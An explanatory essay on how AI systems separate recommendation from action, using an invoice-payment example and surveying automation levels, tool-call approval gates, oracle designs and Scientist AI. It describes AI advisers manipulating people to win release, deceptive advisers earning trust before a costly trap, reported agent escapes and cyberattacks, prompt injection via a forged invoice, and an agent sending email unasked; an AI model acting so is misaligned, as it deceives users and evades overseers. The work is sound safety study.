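# How interfaces between AI systems and people separate recommendation from action

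## The steps between information and action

A decision interface is the part of a system that determines what an AI may tell people, what it may recommend, which actions it may trigger, and who has to agree first. A chatbot that only answers questions needs very little of this control, since its answers change nothing until somebody acts on them. An AI agent needs much more because it can do harm even if nobody follows its advice. In an agent, a language model works through a task by using other software, which may read email, edit files or move money.

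An AI agent that handles a small firm's post might receive an emailed invoice for 4,800 pounds in the name of a supplier the firm has used for years, but with new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice with their own account number, and the two invoices can look identical. The agent could flag the change to the firm's bookkeeper, recommend payment, or pay.

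Handling the payment email can involve six steps. The agent first takes in information: the amount, the account number and the supplier's record on file. It may then make a recommendation, such as "pay this" or "ring the supplier first", which changes nothing until someone or something acts on it. An action request is specific enough for a payment system to carry out, such as paying this sum to this account today. Authorisation is permission for that request, from a person or a program. Execution is the step that changes the world outside the AI, in this case the bank transfer. The last step is a report to the bookkeeper on what happened. A design can merge or omit some of these steps. If the agent pays on its own, the bookkeeper first learns of the new bank details from the report, if the design includes one.

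Long before language models, engineers put computers between people and machinery in an arrangement called supervisory control. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes it as two computers in a chain. One takes the operator's instructions and displays what is happening, and the other drives the equipment. The pilot plans, enters targets, monitors, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result, and errors can occur at each step. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to enter a glide path of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute because of the mode it was in, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

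### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions that designers can automate separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in a single system. The firm might have its agent read every email, check every account number against the supplier file and propose what to do, but keep the bank transfer entirely manual. Another firm might have a clerk read the invoice and decide what to do, and use software to carry out the clerk's instruction. Both firms could be called "partly automated", although they automate different functions.

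Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on human performance, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences could be. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a bookkeeper who used to read invoices may end up reading only an agent's summaries of them.

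For the question of how far to automate, the usual reference is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Most people now cite the summary of it that appeared in the 2000 paper, which runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the machine does | If the bookkeeper does nothing |
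| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | No payment |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No payment |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No payment |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No payment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No payment |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Payment |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Payment |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Payment |
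| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Payment |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Payment, if the machine so decides |

The machine moves from suggesting to acting between levels 4 and 5. Up to level 4, a person has to make the payment. From level 5, the machine makes it, though at level 5 it still needs the person's approval. At level 6, the payment goes ahead even if the person doesn't respond.

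Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects. The A320 worked by consent in one respect, because it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Flight management systems otherwise ran largely by exception and would fly a whole programmed route unless the pilot changed it. In the invoice example, the same recommendation can have opposite results if the bookkeeper is at lunch, because the system would wait under management by consent and act under management by exception.

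From level 7 to the bottom of the table, the levels differ mostly in how much the person learns afterwards. So the scale measures several things, one after another: how far the machine narrows the options, whose permission it needs, and what it reports. This makes some ordinary systems hard to place. An agent that asks before every payment but keeps no record of what it paid would be at level 5 for permission and near the bottom of the table for reporting.

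### The objection to a single scale

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing designs on a single line from human control to full automation. The line implies that designers must give up some of one to get more of the other. He thinks this is false, and he acknowledges that his own earlier writing repeated it. He instead puts human control and automation on separate axes. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since it has to fire before anyone could approve it. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation. A surgical robot can be high on both, because the machinery lets a surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could.

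The two axes also let Shneiderman describe failures caused by too much automation or too much human control. He counts the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software as excessive automation because the designers left it out of the user manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Excessive human control is also dangerous, so an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

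Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, in a comment Shneiderman quotes, that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who work on human-robot teams, object that assigning a level specifies who does a task but not how the person and the machine depend on each other while they do it. They disagree with Shneiderman about the remedy, since Johnson's group designs machines as partners in joint work and Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates.

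Shneiderman seems right about the trade-off. A bookkeeper who can set a spending ceiling, see every pending payment and cancel any of them has far more automation than one who types in each transfer, and arguably more control as well. His claim that the four-function model still has full automation as its underlying goal is less convincing, because the model was proposed as a way to decide which functions to automate and to what extent, with human performance as the first test. His two axes also lose some of the old scale's detail. A programmer can tell from levels 5 and 6 whether a payment should go out if nobody answers, but not from "high human control."

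### How a model's request becomes an action

In many of Shneiderman's examples, engineers built the division between person and machine into a device's hardware, but in a language-model agent the division lies in ordinary software. A language model by itself produces only output such as text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

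In the invoice example, the firm's application might send the model the text of the email and a list of tools, including one that makes payments. The model returns a tool call that names the payment tool and gives the payee, the amount and the new account number. No money has moved yet, because the request is only data in the application's memory. The application's code then runs the payment function and sends the result back to the model, which either makes another call or writes a final answer for the bookkeeper. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, with the application's code again taking the actions the model suggests.

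Because the request exists before anything runs, developers can separate recommendation from execution in code. They can add an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows it. The gate might compare the account number with the supplier file or show the request to the bookkeeper. If the gate is the only route to the payment function, the model cannot get past it by writing more persuasive text to that function.

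But by default the gap is empty. The sample programs in OpenAI's guide run the function as soon as they have read the call, and the basic loop in Anthropic's keeps running tools for as long as the model requests them. A developer who copies either one without adding a check has built an agent in which asking to do something and doing it are practically the same event. (The function in OpenAI's sample returns a horoscope, so no harm done. The loop around a payment function would look the same.)

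Developers cannot always intervene between a model's tool call and its execution. Anthropic can run web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's application sees the call. The developer can decide beforehand whether to enable such a tool, but usually cannot inspect an individual call before it runs, so any check on individual calls has to happen where the tool runs.

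How developers specify the tool also matters. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in anything the application already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool that gets the order number from code. A payment tool built this way would have no field for an account number. The code would take the number from the supplier file, so the details on the new invoice could not reach the bank through that tool, however the model interpreted the email. The drawback is that a genuine change of bank has to wait until someone updates the file. Checking the form of a call is a much weaker protection. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls fit the tool's specification, so it can guarantee that a payment request contains an account number, but it would also accept a fraudster's account number.

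The bookkeeper also learns the outcome through the model. The payment function returns its result to the model, which writes the sentence she reads. If the application keeps its own log of the calls it ran, she has a record that does not depend on the model's wording.

### What role the user has

People often confuse an AI agent's agency with its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools limit, and autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot pay for anything, however long it runs unsupervised, while an agent with one may still have to ask the user before every payment. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is,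 and they define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

At the first level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise, and the user may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

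Sheridan and Verplank place approval at level 5 of 10. Feng and colleagues place it at level 4 of 5, but they also mention it at their lowest level, where an agent may suggest actions but must wait for agreement before taking them. The two cases differ in how much the agent has decided before it asks. In their example of an agent writing a research report, the agent at level 3 may ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues add that if a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to produce a risky result, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that can produce the result alone.

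Other authors name the AI's role instead of the user's, so the same term can have different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes both schemes. In the 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human, and the AI is in the lead. Recent papers also still refer to Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's five roles and traces such levels back to Sheridan and Verplank, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) maps its own five levels onto their ten.

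*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the five roles to classify 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It drew on public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing the products, so it records what companies disclosed. Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, and on six of the platforms an event such as a new email could start a task that then ran with no person involved.

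Staufer and colleagues found that AI agents differed in when they required a user's approval. Four browser agents stopped for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's Comet, also a browser agent, continued on its own once a user had started it. HubSpot's business agents required approval by default, but those that started automatically could run in the background without it. Four of the 30 products in the study acted autonomously and had no documented way for a user to stop them.

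### Five views of the same invoice

People disagree about what the firm should let its agent do. Some think AI should only advise, so the agent may flag the new bank details and recommend what to do, but the bookkeeper makes the transfer herself. Others would let the agent prepare the payment, as long as a person approves the specific transfer and account before the software sends it. A third group would have the firm set limits in advance, such as no payments to an account missing from the supplier file, and have software enforce them on every request. Those who worry most about the bookkeeper's time would have the agent pay routine invoices without asking and interrupt her only when a possible mistake would cost more than the interruption, as a 4,800-pound payment to an unknown account well might. A fifth view is that the interface should strengthen her own judgement, for instance by showing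 her the old and new details and asking what she thinks of the change before it displays the agent's recommendation.

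## The view that AI should advise and only people should act

If the firm's AI can advise the bookkeeper but has no payment tool, its mistakes or hidden goals can affect a payment only if she acts on its advice. Most advocates of this arrangement have had in mind systems much more capable than an invoice reader. Their critics doubt that a person can be much of a check on an AI that knows far more than the person does.

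### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this view in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post on the dispute, quotes his definitions. Both kinds first use their data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its probable effects along the way, and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out the best action. If a machine asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases, a person who sees both can reject the first.

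*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's everyday example of Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could and leaves him to follow or ignore them. He also wrote the idea out as a short program. The program infers what the user wants from the request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. All the planning comes before the last line, where changing "report" to "execute" would turn the tool into an agent.

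Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, thought that much of the danger was in the planning. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that no real planner can check every possible action, just as Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner returns whichever good plan its search method finds, and the user then depends on the explanation. But a chess computer's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

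The obvious repair is to score plans partly on how well the user understands them, but this makes the user's reaction part of what the machine optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon. It has predicted that the patient will respond by suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the answer accurate. If the machine is rewarded for good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, it may say something false because acting on it leads to a high-scoring outcome. In both cases the machine only gives advice, and a person acts on it.

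Later writers kept returning to this difficulty. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes it to the search for powerful plans, so it arises even with an oracle that only prints plans. Eli, a forum commenter who sketched a planning adviser, nearly had it rank plans by how likely a person was to approve them. He chose to rank them by how much the person would like them instead, because ranking by approval would favour plans that deceived the person.

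Yudkowsky said tool AI might turn out to be the right suggestion, and admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what a person's approval adds. Approval adds a good deal in the invoice example, since the bookkeeper can call the supplier on a number she already has. It adds almost nothing in the protein example until somebody tests the protein in a laboratory. So the protection seems to depend on whether the person can check the advice without relying on the adviser.

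### Limiting what an adviser can say or gain

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed oracles, a close relative of tool AI. An oracle is an AI that people confine so that it can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that the confinement works perfectly and that the oracle is still dangerous. In their model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or feigned goodwill. They then looked for designs that would be safe even under these assumptions.

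Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its users have judged safe. The firm's adviser might be limited to "pay", "hold" and "ring the supplier". That leaves no room for a persuasive argument, though "pay" can still be wrong.

Users can easily undo a limit on the length of an oracle's answers by accident. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they cannot score either half until both have arrived, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The same thing can happen with one oracle whose reward builds up over a long series of questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke make each reward depend on a single answer. Short answers can also be self-fulfilling. If an oracle names a share that will rise, investors may bid up its price.

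Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length but gets no reward for an answer that people read. Suppose its users ask what profit a company will make. Before anyone sees the answer, a random draw that the answer cannot affect hides it with a small probability. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system scores it against the real profit once that is known. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

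The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², has this property. Let m and v be the mean and variance of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The average score in those cases is −v − (m − o)², so the oracle's expected reward is:

e × [−v − (m − o)²] + (1 − e) × 0

The oracle controls only o. Neither m nor v depends on o, because both describe cases in which nobody has read the answer. The reward is therefore highest when o = m, the expected profit if the answer stays hidden. An answer that tricks its readers can affect only the case covered by the second term, and that term is zero whatever the readers do. The best answer is the same for any e above zero, but the oracle must not be able to influence e. Under this score a hidden answer never earns more than zero, so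 an answer that made hiding less likely would raise the expected reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers and stayed above zero on the ones people read, as the derivation implies. An oracle scored on public answers could have predicted 10.5 for that company, the only prediction that would make itself exactly true. The experiment illustrates the gap between hidden and public answers but doesn't test safety, since a network this simple could not have manipulated anyone.

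The design has fairly severe limits. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and the oracle must have no way of manipulating that system. The oracle also learns only from answers that nobody gets to use. The design needs extra work for questions that matter only if somebody acts on the answer. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful reply only if somebody tests the treatment even when the reply is hidden. Likewise, if the bookkeeper asks whether the new account really belongs to the supplier, the firm would have to find out independently every time the draw hid the answer. She also cannot ask a second oracle after a hidden answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's reply.

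For warnings, though, people want a prediction of what would happen if nobody heard the warning, because they hope to prevent that outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the model world the machine uses for planning.

### Honest and deceptive advisers in chess

The bookkeeper would have less to check if she could tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying whether people can tell them apart in chess, where machines already play far better than people. One player gets a randomly chosen adviser, and the opponent gets none. Some advisers have learned to help the player win, while others have learned to make the player lose by suggesting moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later.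 The player knows the odds of getting each kind, which are poor enough that ignoring all the advice beats following all of it. The experiment would show whether the player can use the advice to do better than they would by ignoring it.

During training, AIs would fill every role, with more computing power for the advisers, and people could take over as players afterwards. The player would pick a move before seeing the advice, then have to either keep it or switch to one the adviser suggested, so the experimenters could see whether the advice had changed the decision. They would also measure how likely an adviser must be to be honest before players listen. A threshold of 40% would be less encouraging for the use of oracles than one of 20%. If the best strategy was to follow only advice the player could understand, then comprehensibility might be the key to using more powerful oracles safely.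 Results from players who are about to lose would mean very little, because such players should take advice from almost anyone.

An honest adviser can be hard to recognize because a dishonest one can say all the same things. Miller and colleagues show when this matters with a game in which the player opens two of many doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. An honest adviser points to the great prize first, but a dishonest one never would, because nothing it could do at the second door would make up for giving that prize away. So a player who finds the great prize can trust the adviser about the second door.

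If the game also has a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and that does more harm than the great prize does good, a dishonest adviser can give away the prize in order to be believed about the trap. The player can then no longer judge the adviser's honesty from the first door. Payments look more like this version of the game. An adviser that has been right about two hundred small invoices has shown competence, but a dishonest adviser could have done the same while waiting for a large invoice. Miller and colleagues also warn that practice at chess would not prepare people for an oracle able to talk them into acting against their own interests.

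### Splitting the planner from the system that acts

Designers can divide an adviser's work among several systems. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes separating three jobs: modelling the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting. Some AI services would build a scientific model of the world that people could read and review. Others would help people state, in the same formal language, what they want and what must not happen. A planner would then search for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. davidad cites MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned, as evidence that a system divided this way can still perform very well.

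A formal checker would prove limits on what the planner's policy could do, using a whole set of world models in case any single one was wrong. Other AI systems could make the checker faster but could not change its result. The people affected would get reports comparing the policy with what would happen without it, then vote, or use another procedure they had agreed on, to decide whether to deploy it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about explanations, since the planner doesn't produce the evidence for its own plan.

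For davidad's draft proposal to work, people would have to understand a world model accurate enough for the task, find a set of features that reliably separates safe futures from unsafe ones, and make the checking practical in time. davidad thought all of this was plausible and expected any failure to show up before deployment. A commenter replied that a system able to find a policy that passed the checks would also push toward exploiting any gap in the theorem. In 2024 davidad added a note that Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA, had largely replaced the draft.

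The design also departs from the view it started from, that only people should act. Once people have accepted the policy, machines carry it out, possibly for decades. This is plan approval on about the largest scale anyone has suggested. In plan approval, people permit a whole course of work before it starts.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build an AI adviser with no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already presented this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero aims to build a system with plenty of intelligence but very little of the other two.

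In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped containment and launched unrequested cyberattacks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, Bengio argued that people should ask why this happens before deciding what to do about it. He thinks current training puts goals into models by accident. Models learn by imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the answers that human raters like, which selects answers for their effect on the reader.

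*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, which starts with the training data. Most text would go in as a record that somebody said something, so the system would learn from "an email in the supplier's name gives a new account" rather than "the supplier has a new account". Plain factual statements are reserved for measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The predictor learns to assign probabilities to the hypotheses that would explain the records. Asked about the invoice, it would estimate the chance that the account belongs to the supplier rather than try to write what a helpful colleague would say.

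The other main ingredient is consequence-invariant training. Developers never reward a predictor, or choose one version over another, because of what happened after people used its predictions. They may record those events as data for a later training run, but the current run learns from a fixed dataset. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the predictor can still usefully forecast the effects of its own answers. In the fictional companies example, it could calculate that publishing 10.5 would lead to a profit of 10.5. When several predictions would be self-fulfilling, separate, auditable code selects one.

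That code also runs a guardrail. Before it releases an answer or allows an action, it uses the predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of specified harms compared with giving no response. If the increase is above a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing a specified serious harm, even behind the guardrail, is above a set limit:

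chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group possible predictors by how badly each one does on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many consistent false reassurances across many questions, which a random predictor would rarely produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

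The multiplication is valid, but the estimates of C and R rest on arguments, not measurements. The estimate of C seems weaker, because dangerous predictors could be very rare among random networks but much less rare among the networks that a powerful training process tends to reach. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words and use them to steer its answers. They reply that this would require it to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises.

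The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious inputs or agents built on top of the predictor. A forged invoice is a malicious input, and one honest mistake in the predictor's estimate is enough to lose the money. So even if every assumption held, the firm could not use the theorem to decide whether to trust the advice on this payment.

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case resting on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that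 seem too likely to cause harm. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees.

Both plans let AI do more than advise. With the guardrail, one machine acts and another can stop it, and neither step requires a person.

### How an adviser should behave

Most people who take advice from an AI today use a chatbot that has none of these safeguards, and they often follow what it tells them, so how it advises matters too. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes text a developer could add to the document governing a model's behaviour. Under this text, the model is an adviser, not a decision-maker. It should ask questions when it lacks context and give a recommendation when it has enough. If a decision is unusually important, it should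 say so and ask whether the person ought to be making it this quickly, or alone. It should mention options and biases the person may have missed, but hold back if they would find this preachy. One suggested test is whether the user would thank the adviser for it, now or in hindsight.

Forethought also wants the adviser to raise concerns about effects on other people, provided it does so openly. In one of its scenarios, a legislative aide asks which health bills a senator who wants to pass laws and please voters should put first. The model answer recommends bills that meet those aims. It then separately flags a pandemic preparedness bill that is no political winner but could matter enormously, without pretending that the bill fits the aide's request. If the aide disagrees, the adviser should still help, unless helping would cause the kinds of harm that the adviser's other rules forbid.

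For the Forethought note, a researcher put four scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared the replies with the advice the researcher had hoped for. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. The replies were "fairly bad" by this standard. They analysed strategy at length but rarely questioned how the decision was being made. In another, an executive has to divide computing power between teams just before a meeting, and the models went straight into the details of the attached plans. They did better with a product manager considering a career change. The work took a couple of days and relied on one person's taste, and Forethought calls the conclusions very tentative.

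The proposal also conflicts with the reasoning behind the oracle designs. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make sure that an adviser gains nothing by influencing its reader, while Forethought accepts that the adviser will have influence and asks it to be open about how it uses that influence. Openness helps with views the adviser states, but it helps less with what the adviser leaves out, because the bookkeeper cannot weigh a warning she never saw.

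### Whether advisers can compete with agents

Even if somebody built a safe adviser, other people would still have good reasons to build agents, because a system that can act gets more done, better and faster. The writer Gwern made this objection in a 2016 essay, and Steve Byrnes set out to answer it in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. Yudkowsky had already noticed the same pressure in ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought software usually runs without human input because that input is too burdensome to get or adds too little.

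Byrnes gave five replies. If an oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one, or even a safe agent. Some more powerful and less safe design will always be tempting, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and it could stop at oracles. An oracle is harder to turn into something dangerous, whereas a rogue employee could switch off an agent's habit of asking permission. Inspectors could check a rule as simple as "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" (AGIs are AIs with general, human-level abilities), while people would argue endlessly about a rule limiting an agent's impact. Finally, the arrangement might be needed only until better ideas come along, a reply Byrnes called a cop-out with a kernel of truth.

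Readers objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. Byrnes answered that he was assuming that problem was solved and disputing only the claim that oracles would be uncompetitive. Others said that a person who stays formally in charge may make little difference in practice, and that a company under competitive pressure would insist that its next upgrade was still harmless. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

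The reply about a technical barrier has held up worst, because developers can now turn a text-only language model into an agent with a list of tools and public sample code. Gwern's forecast has held up much better, and many of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index already run with little input from their users. LawZero's decision to start with a guardrail for other companies' agents also suggests that it doesn't expect those agents to disappear.

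The bright-line rule is still useful on a smaller scale. A firm can deny its own AI access to the bank account without the rest of the world agreeing to do the same, and an auditor can confirm this by checking the AI's list of tools. But the bookkeeper then has to type every account number herself, which takes time and may introduce mistakes.

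## The view that a person should approve each consequential action

A firm can save its bookkeeper the typing by letting an AI agent fill in the whole transfer, as long as the payment software waits for her approval before it sends any money. This is management by consent, applied only to consequential actions. The agent can still read the post, look up suppliers and draft replies without asking anyone.

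The bookkeeper knows things that the agent's data may not contain. She may remember the supplier's owner complaining about their bank last month, or know that this supplier never invoices before the 20th. A transfer to a fraudster is also hard to reverse, so a phone call beforehand could prevent a loss of 4,800 pounds. If the money goes missing, somebody has to explain the decision, and Feng and colleagues report a concern among scholars that accountability for AI actions is becoming harder to trace. With an approval step, at least one person saw the payment and can say why she agreed to it, though her approval doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

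*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for keeping people in control. It sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the first level, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. At the fifth, the agent can do things that no developer foresaw, including overriding the people in charge.

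Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. They found that some benefits grow along with the risks, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They concluded that people must keep the ability to say "no". They cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error.

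The argument draws on published research and product marketing, so it doesn't measure how often agents at each level do harm. It also supports human control in general more than approval of each action, because people can keep control in other ways, such as fixed limits or an off switch. The missile example seems to show more specifically that a reviewer needs a second source of information. People caught the error because they had a second warning system to check against the first, but a bookkeeper who sees only the agent's account of an invoice has nothing to check it against.

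### Preparing an action and carrying it out

Designers who take this view have to decide which actions are consequential. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests asking whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS also warns developers not to let a language model classify the actions if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A forged invoice could contain text that causes such a model to classify the payment as routine.

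Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what users are willing to let an AI agent do. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a schedule, and identify the final version of an assignment. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

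The students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email task, against 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks, and their trust was lowest there, at 3.10. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it and still expected it to stop for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where the agent does competent work but goes further than the person would have authorised. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder during the scheduling task.

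High stakes alone don't explain the difference. The researchers rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet trust there averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval was lower than for any other task. The agent only named a file and left the student to submit it. So the students seem to have minded most when the agent moved from preparing something to executing it, at least when another person would receive the result.

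The study doesn't establish which feature of the email mattered, because sending it was irreversible, visible to an outsider and socially awkward all at once. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the written question asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encourages complaints. The results show that these students wanted a preview, but not that a preview would have helped them notice a bad email.

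### From proposal to record

Suppose the agent proposes to pay 4,800 pounds today to the account on the emailed invoice. The payment software should accept the proposal only if it is complete. If the agent could fill in the account number later, the bookkeeper would be approving a payment without knowing which account would receive it.

The software then stores the proposal and pauses that piece of work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment, and sends a request to the approver. After approval, the work resumes from the saved copy, so the parameters cannot change while the request is pending. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other tasks, so the rest of the post doesn't have to wait for the bookkeeper.

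Her screen should show what the bank will receive, including the supplier's name, the sum, the date and the full account number. Beside this, it should show the evidence: the email, the supplier's record with the old account number, and a note that nobody has confirmed the change. AWS says a common mistake is to show reviewers only the proposed action, because this turns the review into a formality. It tells developers to save the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences where the reviewer can open them, with the main factors first.

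The bookkeeper also needs to know what the payment will do and whether anyone can undo it. The software can find out what some actions do by trying them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a reviewer sees a report of a command's effects, and the system keeps the resulting state only if the reviewer allows it. The reviewer is a language model, but a person could read the same kind of report. The software can't try out a bank transfer this way, so it has to predict the effects and warn her that the bank may be unable to get the money back.

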